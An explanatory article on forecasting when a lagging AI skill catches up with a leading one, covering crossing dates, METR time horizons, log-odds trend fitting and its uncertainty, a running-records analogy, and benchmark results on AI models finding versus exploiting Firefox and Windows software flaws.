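# Forecasting When a Lagging AI Skill Will Catch Up with a Leading One

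## What it means for one AI skill to catch up with another

Over two weeks in February 2026, Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws in the Firefox web browser. Anthropic then had the model try several hundred times to turn the flaws it had found into working attacks, and it succeeded twice. The company concluded that the model was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, and thought the gap was unlikely to last very long.

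AI models often show one skill well before a closely related one. The skill that appears earlier or more strongly is the leading skill, and the other is the lagging skill. Most people would want to know the date when the lagging skill will catch up, and the forecasting question is whether past scores on the two skills can predict it. "Catch up" has at least three meanings, and the date can fall in different years depending on which one is used.

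### Three dates from one set of scores

In a hypothetical example, two skills have three years of scores on equally difficult tests, and both trends then continue in a straight line.

| Year | Leading skill | Lagging skill | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 50% | 20% | 30 points |
| 2025 | 55% | 35% | 20 points |
| 2026 | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| 2027 (projected) | 65% | 65% | 0 |
| 2028 (projected) | 70% | 80% | −10 points |

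Most people probably take "catching up" to mean reaching an equal score. The score gap, the difference between the two scores at one moment, shrinks by ten points a year and reaches zero in 2027, which is the crossing date.

Catching up can also mean reaching a level the leading skill had in the past. The lagging skill reaches 50% in 2026, and the leading skill was at 50% in 2024. In this sense, the lagging skill has already caught up with the leading skill's 2024 level, with a time lag of two years.

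The threshold date is when the lagging skill passes some fixed level that matters, such as the performance of a human professional, regardless of how good the leading skill is. If professionals score 80% on the test, the threshold date is 2028. If 35% is already enough to do damage or save money, the threshold date was 2025, and anyone who waited for the crossing date would be two years late.

So the same six scores give 2026, 2027 or 2028, depending on how "catch up" is defined, and none of these is a mistake. A prediction that exploiting will catch up with finding "within a year" can't be checked until the forecaster says which definition they are using.

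Some pairs of skills have no crossing date. If two skills start twenty points apart and each gain ten points a year, the gap stays at twenty points as long as the trends hold. It is still useful to know that the lagging skill reaches each score two years after the leading one.

The size of a score gap is also less reliable than people usually assume. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no measure like a thermometer, on which each extra degree means the same amount of extra heat. A small rise in a test score can reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. If so, a gap that falls from 30 points to 10 does not necessarily mean that the difference in ability has shrunk by two thirds. Time lags are more reliable because they depend only on when each skill reached the same score, and stretching or compressing a scale that both skills share doesn't change those dates.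 Rescaling also doesn't change the date of a crossing that has already happened, but it can change the date of a projected one, because a trend that is straight on one scale can curve on another.

### What makes two skills a pair

Plotting scores for two skills on one chart is informative only if the skills are related in some way. The kind of relationship determines whether it makes sense to subtract one score from the other.

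One skill may be a step within the other, as finding a flaw is a step in attacking software. If a test starts from untouched software and asks for a working attack, the model cannot succeed more often than it finds a flaw, so its exploiting score can equal its finding score but never exceed it. If the tester supplies the flaw, as Anthropic did, the exploiting score covers only the remaining step and can be the higher of the two. The Firefox results measure finding in flaws per fortnight and exploiting in successful attacks per several hundred attempts. Because these units differ, the results support "much better at finding" but don't give a gap in percentage points.

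Other pairs of skills can be tested on the same items. A mathematics problem can require a final answer or a proof, and a model can either answer a question or judge whether someone else's answer is right. Both percentages then count the same problems, so subtracting one from the other makes sense, but guessing can distort the difference. If half of the candidate answers are right, a model that guesses at random will judge about 50% of them correctly, while its guesses at open questions will almost always be wrong. A model that scores 60% at judging answers and 40% at producing them is therefore not obviously better at judging.

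The cleanest comparison grades the same output by two standards. For example, when a model writes a program, automatic tests check whether it runs correctly, and the project's maintainers decide whether they would accept it. Because the program is identical, any difference between the scores comes from the standards. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of measurements from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that performance drops substantially when graders judge the work as a whole instead of having an algorithm score it. If the stricter standard includes the looser one, the lagging score can match the leading score but cannot exceed it.

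The remaining pairs of skills involve different tasks, such as working in text and working on a screen. If a model scores 70% on one test and 50% on the other, the gap may reflect only how hard the test-writers made each one. Comparing such scores requires a common unit, and the best-developed candidate is the time people take to do the tasks.

### Measuring skills in human time

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. CyberGym, for example, tests whether a model can reproduce known security flaws. Most benchmarks give a percentage, which is a poor guide to how the model would do on other tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed a unit that applies more broadly, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, where length is the time a human expert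 needs.

They started with 170 tasks, mostly in software. The easiest took a person a few seconds (which of four files is a shell script?), and others took a working day or more. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks against the clock, and the researchers estimated the times for the rest. Then the models attempted the same tasks, and for each model the researchers fitted a curve:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

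Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The values of h and β come from the fit. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer.

METR gives OpenAI's GPT-5 a 50% horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. That is how long the tasks take people; AI agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The chance of success varies between tasks of similar length: on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

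Doubling time is how long a time horizon takes to double. A one-hour horizon that doubles every four months reaches eight hours after a year. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days, about seven months, for the leading models from 2019 to early 2025.

Their data also contain an example of a lag that never closes. Besides the 50% horizon, they calculated an 80% horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. It was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon and doubled at nearly the same pace, every 204 days. A factor of four to six is two to two and a half doublings, so the 80% horizon trailed the 50% horizon by roughly fourteen to eighteen months. The gap in hours kept widening, while the time lag barely changed. This pair cannot have a crossing date, because a model that completes tasks of some length 80% of the time also completes them at least 50%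 of the time.

Human time is still an imperfect common unit. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that tasks get harder for AI in step with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A lagging skill might close a tenfold gap more quickly if its horizon is 3 minutes than if it is 30.

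Errors in the human times affect doubling times less than they affect the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the treatment of those times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, whereas a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people changed horizons by a factor of 2.3. Changing the tasks affects doubling times more. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%. A catch-up date depends on the two skills' horizons as well as their doubling times. At a doubling time of 131 days, an error of a factor of 2.3 in only one skill's horizon would make the time lag wrong by about five months.

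### Where the measurements fail

A test is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer measures progress. In late 2025, Anthropic noticed that Claude Opus 4.5 was close to solving every task in CyberGym, and built a harder evaluation from past Firefox vulnerabilities. Time horizons also saturate when few tasks remain that the models fail. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) quotes an estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In November, METR staff described the capabilities relevant to AI research as getting harder to measure even as they improve (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

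A lagging skill can appear to catch up just because the benchmark for the leading skill is saturated. If the leading skill's score is stuck at 98%, any improvement in the lagging skill's score narrows the measured gap, even if the gap is widening on harder tasks.

Floor effects do the reverse by hiding improvement in the lagging skill. Its scores can stay near zero for years while it improves, and a forecaster who extrapolates from them will predict that AI never acquires the skill. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, so it would have scored close to zero on a test made up only of tasks of a minute or longer. Kwa and colleagues therefore added 66 tasks of 1 to 30 seconds.

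The measured gap between two skills also depends on elicitation, which covers the prompts, tools, attempts and computing budget that testers use to draw a skill out of a model. METR ran OpenAI's o3 on the same tasks in two software set-ups and got a horizon of 94 minutes in one and 78 in the other. The difference is modest and the confidence intervals overlap heavily, though a task-by-task comparison found o3 significantly better in the first set-up. Elicitation can distort a comparison of two skills more than a measurement of one. If testers spend a month refining the tools for finding flaws and an afternoon on those for exploiting them, part of the measured gap comes from that difference in effort.

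### Who wants which date

Defenders of software want to know how long models will remain better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, because during that time maintainters can repair flaws before attackers get much use out of the same models. This period ends at a threshold date, when exploiting flaws becomes cheap and reliable enough to be dangerous, even if models never become as good at it as they are at finding flaws. Defenders also need the forecast early. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, announced its repairs on 6 March 2026, as Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reported. Thirty-two days later, Anthropic disclosed how proficient a newer model, Claude Mythos, was at both finding and exploiting flaws. A month's notice is too short for many companies, which take weeks or months to patch a flaw after its disclosure, according to Alspach (2026) in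 *Six Months After Mythos, Here’s How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management*.

AI developers need time to prepare safeguards. Kwa and colleagues point out that many developers have committed to choosing precautions based on measures of specific capabilities. Such a commitment works only if the precaution is ready when the capability appears. Some developers also set target dates for reaching a capability threshold. OpenAI aimed to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company reached that goal and next aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People at the company still set the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

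A general level of ability is of limited help to employers deciding what to delegate. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's figures for its own research work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). Because these are different tasks, the spread is not strictly a score gap, but a manager can use it to decide which work to hand over first.

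METR's time horizons are based on how long tasks take people who are new to the project, much like newly hired contractors. When Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with the regular maintainers of METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same issues. At that rate, eight hours of a contractor's work equals roughly half an hour to an hour and a half of a maintainer's. An employer who treats an eight-hour horizon as an experienced employee's working day will therefore set the threshold date too early.

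## How a catch-up date is calculated and how uncertain it is

Calculating a crossing date takes one division. Suppose the leading skill scores L today and gains a per year, so that after t years it scores L + a·t. The lagging skill starts from a lower score, G, gains b per year and reaches G + b·t. Setting the two equal and solving for t gives:

t = (L − G) / (b − a)

The time until the lines cross is the present gap divided by the lagging skill's slope minus the leading skill's slope. If the slopes are equal, the lines never cross, and the lagging skill stays behind by a constant time, which is the gap divided by the shared slope. If the leading skill is improving faster, the result is negative, which means the lines crossed in the past and are now moving apart.

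Most of the uncertainty in a catch-up date comes from the denominator, which is the difference between the two skills' slopes. A forecaster estimates each slope from a limited number of models, and subtracting one estimate from the other can leave a small difference with a large error.

### A worked example

A straight line fitted to percentage scores can rise above 100% or fall below 0%. Forecasters can avoid this by first converting the scores to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A score of 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 1.39, 20% becomes −1.39 and 99% becomes 4.6. Every point on a straight line fitted to log-odds converts back to a percentage between 0 and 100.

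In an invented example, the leading skill is at 80% and gains 0.8 log-odds a year, while the lagging skill is at 20% and gains 2.0. The gap is 2.77 log-odds and the slopes differ by 1.2, so the lagging skill catches up in about 2.3 years, when both are at about 96%. Researchers have measured real pairs of slopes like these for code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept.

Now suppose the slope difference has a standard error of 0.5 and the gap has no error. The 95% range for the slope difference is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 0.22 to 2.18. Dividing the gap of 2.77 by those two numbers gives a crossing between 1.3 and 12.6 years away. The early end is one year before the central estimate and the late end is ten years after it, because when the divisor is near zero, a small change in it changes the result a lot.

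Measuring today's gap more precisely would barely narrow the range. If each score comes from 100 independent tasks, the gap has a standard error of about 0.35, and including that error widens the range only to between 1.2 and 12.7 years. This calculation treats the errors in the gap and the slopes as independent. In practice, a lucky latest score for the lagging skill both shrinks the gap and steepens the slope, which widens the range a little more. Better estimates of the slopes would narrow the range, but they require scores from more models over a longer period.

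A threshold date is usually less uncertain than a crossing date. To rise from 20% to 90%, the lagging skill must gain 3.58 log-odds, which takes 1.8 years at 2.0 a year. If the two slopes contribute equally to the error of 0.5, each has a standard error of about 0.35, and the range for the threshold date is 1.3 to 2.7 years. That range is about a year and a half wide, compared with about eleven years for the crossing date estimated from the same data.

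### When the range has no end

If the standard error in the example were 0.65 instead of 0.5, the range for the slope difference would run from −0.07 to 2.47. That range includes zero, so the trends could be parallel. The data would then rule out a crossing in the next 1.1 years but would not put an upper limit on the crossing date.

Fieller's theorem, which the statistician Edgar Fieller published in 1940, covers this situation. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, sets out the method for any ratio of two uncertain quantities, including the date at which a fitted line reaches a given value. With D for the gap and S for the slope difference, the 95% range contains every t for which D − t·S is statistically indistinguishable from zero:

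|D − t·S| ≤ 1.96 · √(σ_D² − 2t·σ_DS + t²·σ_S²)

σ_D and σ_S are the standard errors, σ_DS is the covariance between the two estimates, and 1.96 assumes roughly normal errors. The range is finite at both ends only if S differs significantly from zero. Otherwise the data rule out only a limited span of dates or, if the gap is also close to zero relative to its standard error, no dates at all.

Some common methods can never give an infinite range. One shortcut approximates the ratio with a straight line and puts equal margins on either side of the estimate. In the worked example, it gives a range of 0.4 to 4.2 years, which starts too early and ends eight years too soon. Franz cites a proof that any such method can miss its stated confidence level by an arbitrary amount. This includes the ordinary bootstrap, which resamples the data many times and takes the middle 95% of the answers. The shortcut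 works well when the denominator is many standard errors from zero, but this is seldom true when two skills improve at similar rates.

Publishing only the forecasts with finite ranges causes a similar problem. An infinite range always counts as containing the true date, so leaving those forecasts out lowers the success rate of the rest, and the published 95% ranges can contain the true date much less than 95% of the time. The median of simulated crossing dates is safer to report than the average. When the denominator has a normal distribution, the ratio has no mean, so a few simulations with slopes that barely differ can move the average by centuries.

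All these ranges assume that both trends stay straight.

### Percentages or log-odds

The scale also changes the date. At the start of the worked example, the leading skill is gaining 12.8 percentage points a year and the lagging skill 32. If those rates stayed constant, the 60-point gap would close after 3.1 years, with both skills at an impossible 120%.

| Years from now | Leading, log-odds trend | Lagging, log-odds trend | Leading, percentage trend | Lagging, percentage trend |
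|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| 1 | 90% | 65% | 93% | 52% |
| 2 | 95% | 93% | 106% | 84% |
| 3 | 98% | 99% | 118% | 116% |

The two methods start from the same scores and the same rates of improvement, but after a year their forecasts for the lagging skill differ by 13 points. The log-odds method gives a catch-up date about ten months earlier.

Log-odds is the better default because benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve over time, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, and log-odds turns the standard S-curve into a straight line. The straight line is still an assumption. Guessing alone scores 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, and a perfect model scores less than 100% on a test with faulty questions. In both cases, the log-odds of the raw score follow a curve even when ability rises steadily. A forecaster who gets dates years apart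 from two reasonable scales should report both dates.

### The same calculation with time horizons

Time horizons grow by doubling, so the natural unit for a gap is the number of doublings. If one horizon is R times as long as another, the gap is log₂ R doublings. When both horizons double at the same rate, the time lag is:

time lag = log₂ R × doubling time

In Kwa and colleagues' data, the 80% horizon was about five times shorter than the 50% horizon, or 2.3 doublings behind. That is a lag of about 16 months at the long-run doubling time, but only about 10 months at the 4.3-month doubling time that METR has measured since 2023.

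The lag is shorter because models now get through the same 2.3 doublings sooner, not because they have become more consistent. A model with a 50% horizon of five hours would still have an 80% horizon of one hour. The time lag between any two skills separated by a fixed ratio shrinks when progress speeds up, so a falling lag is weak evidence that the lagging skill is catching up. A forecaster also needs to check whether the ratio is falling.

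When the two horizons double at different rates, the crossing formula applies, with slopes in doublings per year, but it is easy to misuse. The 80% and 50% horizons double every 204 and 207 days, respectively, so their slopes differ by 0.026 doublings a year. If we divide the gap of 2.3 doublings by 0.026, we get a prediction that the 80% horizon will overtake the 50% horizon in about ninety years, which is impossible by definition. The three-day difference is well within the margin of error, so the trends should be treated as parallel.

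Small errors matter just as much for pairs that could cross. Suppose two horizons are a factor of five apart and both really double every 4.3 months. If a forecaster underestimates the lagging one's doubling time by 10%, the formula predicts a crossing in seven and a half years instead of never. So the margin of under 10% that ErnestScribbler found for METR's doubling times is much less reassuring about the difference between two trends than about a single trend.

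### Is the ratio still about five?

The answer depends on how the analyst fits the curve. In *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, tdo (2025) quoted METR's 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025, which makes the ratio of its 50% horizon to its 80% horizon 5.5. A comment on *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, also on LessWrong, gives ratios of 7.1 for Grok 4, 8.5 for a version of DeepSeek R1 and 10.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. The commenter found no consistent trend before Opus 4.5. For Opus 4.6, METR's standard fit gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, a ratio of about 10.

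A ratio that doubles would mean that models' reliability was falling behind their best performance. But METR (2026), in a review of its own modelling assumptions, gives good reason to think that most of the increase comes from the fitting method. In METR's model, the ratio depends only on β, the steepness with which a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer:

50% horizon / 80% horizon = 4^(1/β)

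Models occasionally fail very easy tasks. Such failures are nearly impossible under the standard curve, so a few of them flatten the fit, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. METR tested this by changing Opus 4.6's results to success on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this change could only improve the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours, bringing the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon below five.

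METR also tried giving all models the same steepness. Opus 4.6 then had a 50% horizon of a little over 8 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 35 minutes, a ratio of 5.2. A shared steepness forces the ratio to be the same for every model, so this fit can't show whether the ratio has changed. However, it predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than any alternative METR tried. Fithian repeated the comparison with different scoring rules, and the shared steepness did better on 11 of 12.

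A ratio of about five is still the best estimate, and there is no solid evidence that it has changed. For Opus 4.6, the standard fit implies a lag of 14 or 15 months at the recent pace, and the shared fit implies 10 months. A forecaster has to choose between these fits before extrapolating.

Fithian found that difficulty hardly changes with task length between 2 and 30 minutes, so even a fixed ratio in difficulty need not be a fixed ratio in minutes. If a model's 50% horizon is above that range and its 80% horizon is inside or below it, the two will be far apart in minutes but not unusually far apart in difficulty.

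### Why skills move together

Parallel trends are common because much of what improves one skill improves the others. Larger training runs and better algorithms raise scores on many benchmarks at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built a statistical model on this idea at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. They gave each AI model a single ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a steepness, α:

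score = σ(α · (C − D))

As in the time-horizon formula, σ is the logistic function, so a model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The researchers fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Though simple, it explained 81% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Ability at the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year. Observational scaling laws, an earlier approach by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, also combine many benchmarks into overall measures of ability. Unlike this method, they make assumptions about training compute.

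If a single ability determined every score, two benchmarks with the same steepness would keep a constant gap in log-odds and never cross. The time lag between them would be the difference in difficulty divided by the rate at which ability grows. At a growth rate of 0.55 units a year, a benchmark 0.55 units harder than another would trail it by a year. Faster progress would shrink every lag by the same proportion. Ho and colleagues estimate that ability grew by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 after, which would have cut a 19-month lag to 10 months without changing the gap.

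Scores on two benchmarks with different steepness would cross, but the crossing would have little to do with the skills. Steepness reflects how widely a benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If the lagging skill's test has tasks of similar difficulty and the leading skill's test has a wide mix, the lagging score will rise faster and eventually overtake the leading one. Replacing some of the tasks would move the crossing date even if the AI models stayed the same.

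The shared factor helps in estimating threshold dates when few models have taken the lagging skill's test. The skill's own slope is then very uncertain, so a forecaster can use the general trend instead. Ho and colleagues suggest this for benchmarks with few results, as long as the forecaster checks that a single ability describes the benchmark well.

A shared factor is much less useful for forecasting crossing dates than for fitting scores. Subtracting one skill's slope from the other's removes most of what the two have in common. The remainder comes from differences between the tests and from variation the shared factor doesn't explain, so a model can fit the scores very well and still forecast the gap poorly.

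Specialisation accounts for some of what it fails to explain. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues also cite an analysis by Greg Burnham, which found a second factor behind the scores and named it "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. The gap between coding and vision therefore depends on which company's models the forecaster plots, and it can jump when a different company takes the lead.

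The shared scale also misses differences between benchmarks and ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of Epoch's index, which uses the Rosetta Stone method, but Astra scored 17 points lower than Fable on the work tasks. Neither met the standard Epoch expects of employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80% horizons inferred from the same index with figures from inside two AI companies. The inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's, a gap of about five doublings. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon had grown more slowly since June than the extrapolations. However, the comparison mixes different kinds of task, and METR expects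 horizons to differ by orders of magnitude between domains.

### What distorts a slope

A floor effect can leave a slope almost undefined. In the worked example, suppose the lagging skill scored zero two years ago and scores 20% now. Zero has no finite log-odds, so the analyst has to replace it with a small, unmeasured number, and the choice of number can move the crossing date by a year. Using 0.5% gives a slope of 1.95 a year and a crossing in 2.4 years, while 0.1% gives a slope of 2.76 a year and a crossing in 1.4 years.

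In the Rosetta Stone model, floor effects make the lagging skill look further behind than it is. Ho and colleagues think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because nearly all the scores on them were close to the bottom of the S-curve.

Saturation flattens the leading skill's slope and makes the predicted crossing earlier. If 5% of the questions on both tests are faulty, no model can score above 95%. In the worked example, the leading skill's measured slope over the next year would be 0.61 instead of 0.8, and the predicted crossing would move from 2.3 years away to 2.0. The error grows as the scores approach the ceiling. The true crossing, at 96%, would be above the ceiling and therefore impossible to observe.

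Changes in elicitation can be mistaken for progress in the model itself. Suppose the lagging skill gained 2.0 log-odds last year, of which 0.5 came from testers giving the model better tools. That 0.5 is a real gain, but testers can make it only once. Without it, the slope is 1.5 and the crossing is 4.0 years away instead of 2.3. METR chooses and adjusts its software set-up for each new model on a small group of practice tasks. This keeps weak set-ups from holding models back, but it also means that better set-ups contribute to the trend. Many of the scores that Ho and colleagues collected from outside sources came from set-ups that differed from model to model.

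The analysis can also distort a trend. Until March 2026, METR's fitting procedure contained a mistake that tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, which made progress look faster than it was. Correcting it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The choice of tasks had a larger effect on Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon falls from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes if METR counts only the tasks it has kept private. A few public tasks on AI research, at which this model was unusually good, account for nearly all of the difference. The difference equals about three months of progress at the recent pace.

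The slope sometimes changes. Ho and colleagues showed that a forecaster extrapolating in September 2024 would have underestimated the following year's progress, because companies then began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reacting quickly to such a change risks false alarms. In simulations, their method usually detected a doubling of the rate of progress within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the runs that had none.

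### When women were going to outrun men

*Will women soon outrun men?* (Whipp and Ward, 1992), published in *Nature*, forecast when women's running records would catch up with men's. Whipp and Ward plotted the average speed of world-record runs, decade by decade, and fitted straight lines. From 200 to 1,500 metres, women's records were improving by 14 to 18 metres per minute each decade, about twice as fast as men's. In the marathon, women's records were improving by 37.75 metres per minute each decade and men's by 9.18. The extended lines crossed in 1998 for the marathon and in the first half of the twenty-first century for the other distances.

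The women's marathon record did not catch up with the men's in 1998. It was still behind in 2019, when Brigid Kosgei set a women's record of 2:14:04 and the men's record was 2:01:39. Rohrer (2024), in *Researcher bias and the enduring gap*, calculated that the average gap between men's and women's records across the Olympic running events was 10.2% in January 1990 and 11.2% in January 2024. The forecast period for the shorter races runs until 2050, but the gap has not been closing for over thirty years.

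The forecast looked doubtful from the start. Traced back from the predicted crossing, the line for the women's marathon puts the 1992 time at about 2 hours 10 minutes, faster than Kosgei ran in 2019. For 2019 itself, the line gives about 1 hour 39 minutes, which is as unrealistic as a test score of 120%. Whipp and Ward acknowledged that the rate of improvement might slow, and wrote that only the future would show whether it did. Rohrer replies that it had already slowed in the 1980s, and that they fitted a straight line to data that included the slowdown.

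The women's slope was so steep because women gained far more opportunities to race and to earn money from racing during the 1970s and early 1980s, a change that could happen only once. A team led by Sparling compared the world's 100 best men and women at 1,500 metres and in the marathon from 1980 to 1996. Men were about 11% faster in both events, with little variation over the period, according to the Los Angeles Times article *In Running, ‘La Difference’ May Be Genetic, Study Suggests*. In *The gender difference in distance running performance has plateaued* (1998), the team observed that women's opportunities to train and compete had become nearly equal to men's, and expected the remaining difference to stay fairly constant.

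In 2004 Tatem and colleagues extrapolated the winning times in Olympic 100-metre finals and predicted that women would overtake men in 2156. They assumed that finishing time improves in a straight line, whereas Whipp and Ward had assumed that speed does. Rohrer points out that the two assumptions can't both be true, since speed is distance divided by time. Tatem's team did publish a range, which Scientific American gave as 2064 to 2788. The range is lopsided, as Fieller's method would lead one to expect, extending 92 years before 2156 and 632 years after it. It is also calculated from two straight-line trends, but women's and men's world records had stopped converging about twenty years before the forecast.

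## Finding software flaws and exploiting them

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do something its owner hasn't allowed. A proof of concept shows that the flaw is real, usually by crashing the program. An exploit uses the flaw for an attacker's benefit, for example by running the attacker's code on someone else's computer. Turning a crash into an exploit takes a lot of skilled work, and many flaws never yield an exploit.

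Software also has defences that limit the damage an attacker can do. A browser's sandbox, for example, confines the part of the browser that runs code from websites. An attacker who takes over that part must still break out of the sandbox to reach the rest of the computer. Exploiting a flaw is therefore much easier when testers switch off such defences, as they did in the Firefox experiments.

### The Firefox experiments

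Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that they scanned nearly 6,000 source files with Claude Opus 4.6 and sent Mozilla 112 reports. The search found 22 flaws in Firefox. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, which is almost a fifth of the number of high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in all of 2025.

For the exploiting test, the researchers asked for an attack that could read and write a file on the target machine. The several hundred attempts cost about $4,000 and produced only two exploits. The researchers estimated that finding a flaw cost about a tenth as much as exploiting one. Both exploits worked only in a test environment without Firefox's sandbox and some of its other defences, so they would have failed against an ordinary copy of the browser.

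That was on 6 March 2026. On 7 April, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that a new model had written working exploits for the Firefox flaws 181 times and gained partial control of the program in 29 more attempts.

According to Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, which describes the model's safety tests, the company turned the task into a formal test after the March experiment. The test had 50 groups of crashes and five trials for each group, or 250 trials in all. Mythos Preview's success rate was therefore 72.4%. The model had to read a secret file and copy it to another place, and it earned half marks for partial control. It worked against Firefox's JavaScript engine, the component that runs code from websites, again without the sandbox and other extra defences. Each March attempt had focused on one flaw.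 In the formal test, the model started from one group of crashes but could look through all of them and pick the most promising.

Opus 4.6 did no better on the new format, so the format doesn't explain the jump. *Firefox 147*, a transcription of the chart in the system card, gives that model's success rate as 0.8%, which is again two exploits. Anthropic has since published results for three more models.

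| Model | Released | Full exploits in 250 trials | At least partial control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 2 (0.8%) | 15.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 181 (72.4%) | 84.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 221 (88.4%) | 90.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 131 (52.4%) | 87.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 245 (98.0%) | at least 98.0% |

Mythos Preview succeeded in 72% of trials, but almost every success used the same two flaws, whichever crash the model started from. Anthropic ran the test again without those two flaws, and Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models. Across both versions of the test, it exploited four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited one, unreliably. The number of successful trials therefore rose about ninetyfold, while the number of flaws exploited rose fourfold. Both increases matter for security, because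 an attacker needs only one flaw that works, while a developer needs the count of distinct flaws to know how many are now dangerous.

Removing the two flaws also raised the score of a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Based on a few transcripts, Anthropic guesses that Sonnet had picked out those two flaws as the best candidates, focused on them and failed, and that it explored the other flaws more thoroughly once the two were gone. If so, its score on the main test understated its ability.

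### Was the prediction a forecast from a trend?

Ben Asher and colleagues based their prediction on "the rate of progress", but they gave no date and did not define the gap. The full-exploit scores available to them could hardly have supported a date. Sonnet 4.6 scored about zero and Opus 4.6 succeeded twice, so a line through those results could have almost any slope. The partial-control results were more useful for forecasting. Sonnet 4.6 reached at least that stage in 4.4% of trials and Opus 4.6 in 15.2%.

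Carlini and colleagues wrote on 7 April that they were describing what they had found with Mythos Preview "over the past month", so Anthropic was testing the new model at about the time it published the prediction. The March post does not mention the model. A forecaster who has seen the next model, or expects to see it within days, has an advantage that outsiders cannot get from published scores. The prediction may still have been a sincere reading of the trend, but its quick success is weak evidence that outsiders could have made the same forecast.

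Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically to write exploits. Carlini and colleagues attribute this skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision. That fits a shared factor behind many skills, but a shared factor alone would have improved the finding and exploiting of flaws by similar amounts in log-odds. Checking this requires tests that score both skills on the same software.

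### Both skills on the same flaws

*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on flaws that already had a public fix. (An "N-day" is a flaw that has been known for some number of days, while a "zero-day" is one the software's maintainers don't know about.) The test used 18 flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine and 21 in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Each model first had to produce a proof of concept that triggered the flaw, and then an exploit, with three trials per flaw at each stage.

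| Software and model | Proofs of concept | Exploits | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox (18 flaws), Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 | 50 points |
| Firefox (18 flaws), Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 | 33 points |
| Windows (21 flaws), Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 0 | 71 points |
| Windows (21 flaws), Mythos Preview | 18 | 8 | 48 points |

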